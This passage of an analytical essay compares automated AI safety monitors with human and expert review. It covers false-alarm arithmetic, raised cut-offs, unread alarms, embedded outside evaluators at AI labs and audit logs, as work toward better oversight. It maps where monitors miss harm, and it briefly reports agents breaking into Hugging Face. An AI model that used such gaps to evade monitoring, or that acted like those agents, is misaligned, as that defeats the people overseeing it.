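| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 101 | 112 |
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 101 | 1,112 |

The number of reviewers hardly changes, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless interactions. The base rate determines how much work it takes to find each harmful case. In the bottom row, a reviewer would read alarms for about 11 working days to find one harmful case. Such reviewers may well start to dismiss alarms without reading them properly, much as hospital staff silence theirs.

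The company could raise the cut-off. Suppose a higher cut-off catches 70 of 100 harmful interactions a day and flags only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. The company would have about 1,070 alarms a day and need 11 reviewers. It would save 90 salaries but miss 20 more harmful interactions every day. That might be a good trade if the harm is an insult, but not if it is help with a weapon.

The company could instead keep the original cut-off and have a slower, more careful model reread all 10,089 alarms. If this second model kept 90 percent of the correct alarms and threw out 95 percent of the false ones, 81 correct alarms and about 500 false ones would remain, which six reviewers could handle. This is better than the higher cut-off on both counts, although two models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes. A company with too many false alarms may therefore find it cheaper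 to add automation than people.

Missed cases are much harder to study than false alarms. In the original example, ten harmful interactions are hidden among nearly 990,000 that the monitor didn't flag. If ten reviewers together read 1,000 of these at random each day, they would find a harmful one about every 99 days. The company can learn faster by running known harmful examples through the monitor and counting how many it catches, though invented examples may be easier to catch than real ones.

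### Few direct comparisons with human reviewers

Few published studies from 2025 and 2026 compare the accuracy of people and automated monitors on the same AI transcripts. The clearest recent numbers come from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which instead tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research.

An AI model wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points. The AI models then had to pick the better proposal in each pair. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' judgment 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for other researchers.

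Both figures are rough. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so 60 percent is hard to distinguish from chance. The human figure covers only clear cases. Researchers agreed with one another 53 percent of the time before discussing the proposals, and 68 percent of the time on confident judgments made after discussion. Agreement reached 77 percent once Baig and colleagues also dropped the close calls. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that about ten minutes per proposal was too little to form a considered opinion, and that the model also had few resources.

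Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69 percent of them. If those 74 are among the 92, it agreed with the researchers on only about four of the other 18, worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A consistent mistake like that may be easier to fix than random guessing.

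TASTE scores models on how well they match researchers' preferences among proposals, so it can't show whether people are better than machines at spotting misbehaviour. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones led to useful research, and a model with better judgment than the researchers would score lower whenever it disagreed with them. Reviewers can often check a monitor's alarm against a fact, however, such as whether an agent deleted files without permission.

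The two tasks also differ in how common the target is. In TASTE, one proposal in each pair is the better one, while in the monitoring example only one interaction in 10,000 is harmful. A judge who is right 77 percent of the time can help choose between two proposals, but one who flagged 23 percent of harmless interactions would raise about 230,000 false alarms a day.

Research by OpenAI is closer to monitoring. Its AI judges looked for problems in conversations where the user's mood had worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for model behavior, and some of the problems seemed imperceptible to users. This suggests that AI judges can find things people overlook. But users aren't trained reviewers, and the AI judges identified the problems, so the result doesn't show whether AI judges or expert reviewers would be more accurate.

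There is little direct evidence, so the best guide may be the record of officials who overrule risk scores, and that record is mostly poor. Allegheny County's child-welfare workers did better because they had other information about the families. A reviewer who sees only an agent's transcript has no other information. Human review probably adds most when it is done by the person who gave the agent its task, because that person knows what work they intended. OpenAI tells customers to have the user or operator compare that intended work with what a stopped agent did.

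### Pressure for more human review

False alarms are one reason for companies to involve people. Anthropic prioritized wide coverage over precision so it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and promised to improve precision later. In Anthropic's apps, a biologist with a harmless question may therefore get an answer from a weaker model. A false alarm can be more disruptive in OpenAI's system, because customers have no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped. Either company could let users appeal to a person, but it could instead improve the classifier.

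Legal duties of human oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, add some pressure to switch to expert review, but an organisation can meet them while keeping its automated monitors.

The demand for credible outsiders has had a more visible effect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, where they could check, for example, whether a company's monitors cover all the AI systems it runs.

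In October, Anthropic began an arrangement in which six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

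OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, announcing that four organisations will examine the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for problems such as deception. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI for the review. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

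The US government has asked for something similar. On 3 December, it agreed deadlines with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to set up their own teams for checking model safety and to bring in outside auditors for the same task. The agreement is voluntary, with no penalty for missing the deadline. The companies also set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

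### How independent are the outsiders?

Some critics doubt that these outside assessors can do the job. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow access, and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages, although OpenAI promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

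In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and has social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. The bank comparison is weakest on this last point, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. But METR has shown some willingness to use what independence it has by publicly criticising Anthropic's evidence.

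Another difficulty is who pays the evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what evaluators publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. In a letter of 4 December titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a British parliamentary committee's request for the full version of METR's October assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the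 committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy.

If outsiders can't check an expert's evidence, they have to trust the expert. That problem pushed Porter's engineers towards fixed rules. Repeatable tests would help. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks such tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. If an auditor reports that a monitor caught 84 of 100 standard test cases, readers can compare that result with next year's, even if the company redacts how the monitor works.

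### Volume, speed and cost

The pressures towards automation are simpler and probably stronger. If each reviewer reads 100 interactions a day and costs $250 a day, reading everything in the example would take 10,000 reviewers and cost $2.5 million a day. Reading only the alarms would cost about $25,000 a day.

People are also slow. A classifier can block a dangerous answer before the user sees it, but a human reviewer could do that only if every user were willing to wait. OpenAI's automated monitor acts too late in some cases, and a person reading the same actions would usually respond even later.

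Sometimes a reviewer would have little to read. OpenAI warns that an alert may arrive without a reason, for example when a customer has arranged for OpenAI not to retain the customer's data. Even when a reason is included, it is only a category of problem.

These pressures mostly apply to different decisions from the ones outsiders want to examine. A company has to judge a million interactions a day, which only software can do. It decides whether its monitors are good enough perhaps a few times a year, so people have time to do that. Automated monitoring and expert review can therefore grow at the same time.

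### Auditing a monitor or replacing it

Experts can audit a monitor, leaving its alarms in place and checking whether they work, or they can replace it and decide for themselves which interactions are dangerous.

| | Auditing the monitor | Replacing the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks out suspicious interactions | Software | Experts |
| What the experts examine | Cut-offs, coverage, missed cases, unread alarms | The interactions themselves |
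| If the experts leave | The alarms continue | Nobody raises alarms |

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are audits. Jotautaitė proposes six claims about monitoring that independent evaluators could test, such as how much the monitors cover and whether the company discloses what they find. Such an audit supports a mechanical signal because it can provide the validation that many formulas lack.

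Expert review can gradually come to override automated monitoring, even while the monitoring continues. Suppose the number of serious alarms doubles in March, and the company replies that its auditor judged the risk low the previous autumn. The company is then giving the auditor's earlier opinion more weight than the new alarms.

Staff who review alarms are somewhere in between, since each alarm they dismiss is an override. As with the dam engineers' cancellations, a high share of correct dismissals is weak evidence of careful review when most alarms are false. The company could test whether reviewers are paying attention by adding known harmful cases to the queue and counting how many they dismiss.

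### What drift would look like

The most likely form of drift is a higher cut-off for alerts. Reviewers can't keep up, so someone raises the cut-off without checking how many more harmful interactions the monitor will miss. A company could also turn an automatic stop into an advisory alert, or keep the alarms but stop reading most of them. It might have good reasons for any of these changes, but they count as drift if it gives people more authority without comparing their decisions with the monitor's on the same cases.

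The opposite mistake is just as possible. A company that replaces its human reviewers with an AI judge without testing both on the same alarms has no better evidence for its choice than a company that replaces the AI judge with human reviewers.

Outsiders could detect some of this from simple counts. Suppose daily alarms fall from 10,000 to 1,000, and the company says misuse has declined. Only 90 of the original 10,000 alarms were correct, so even if all misuse stopped, the total would fall by less than 1 percent. The monitor, its coverage or the ordinary traffic must have changed. A log of changes to the cut-off, like the one EU banks must keep for overrides, would help show which.

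The log should also record how many alarms people read, how many they dismissed and what later turned out to be true. The company would need to test the monitor on the same known cases before and after each change to tell whether it has improved or just become more lenient. If false alarms fall and the monitor still catches 90 of 100 known cases, it has probably improved. If it now catches only 70, reviewers have fewer alarms to read because the monitor is missing more harm.

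Companies don't share most of these records and may not keep them at all. OpenAI tells customers that its alerts don't provide a complete audit history, so customers who want one have to build it themselves. Embedded evaluators are better placed to ask for the company's own logs. Transluce plans to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. An auditor of monitors could likewise publish which records of cut-offs and unread alarms it asked for and which the company declined to provide.
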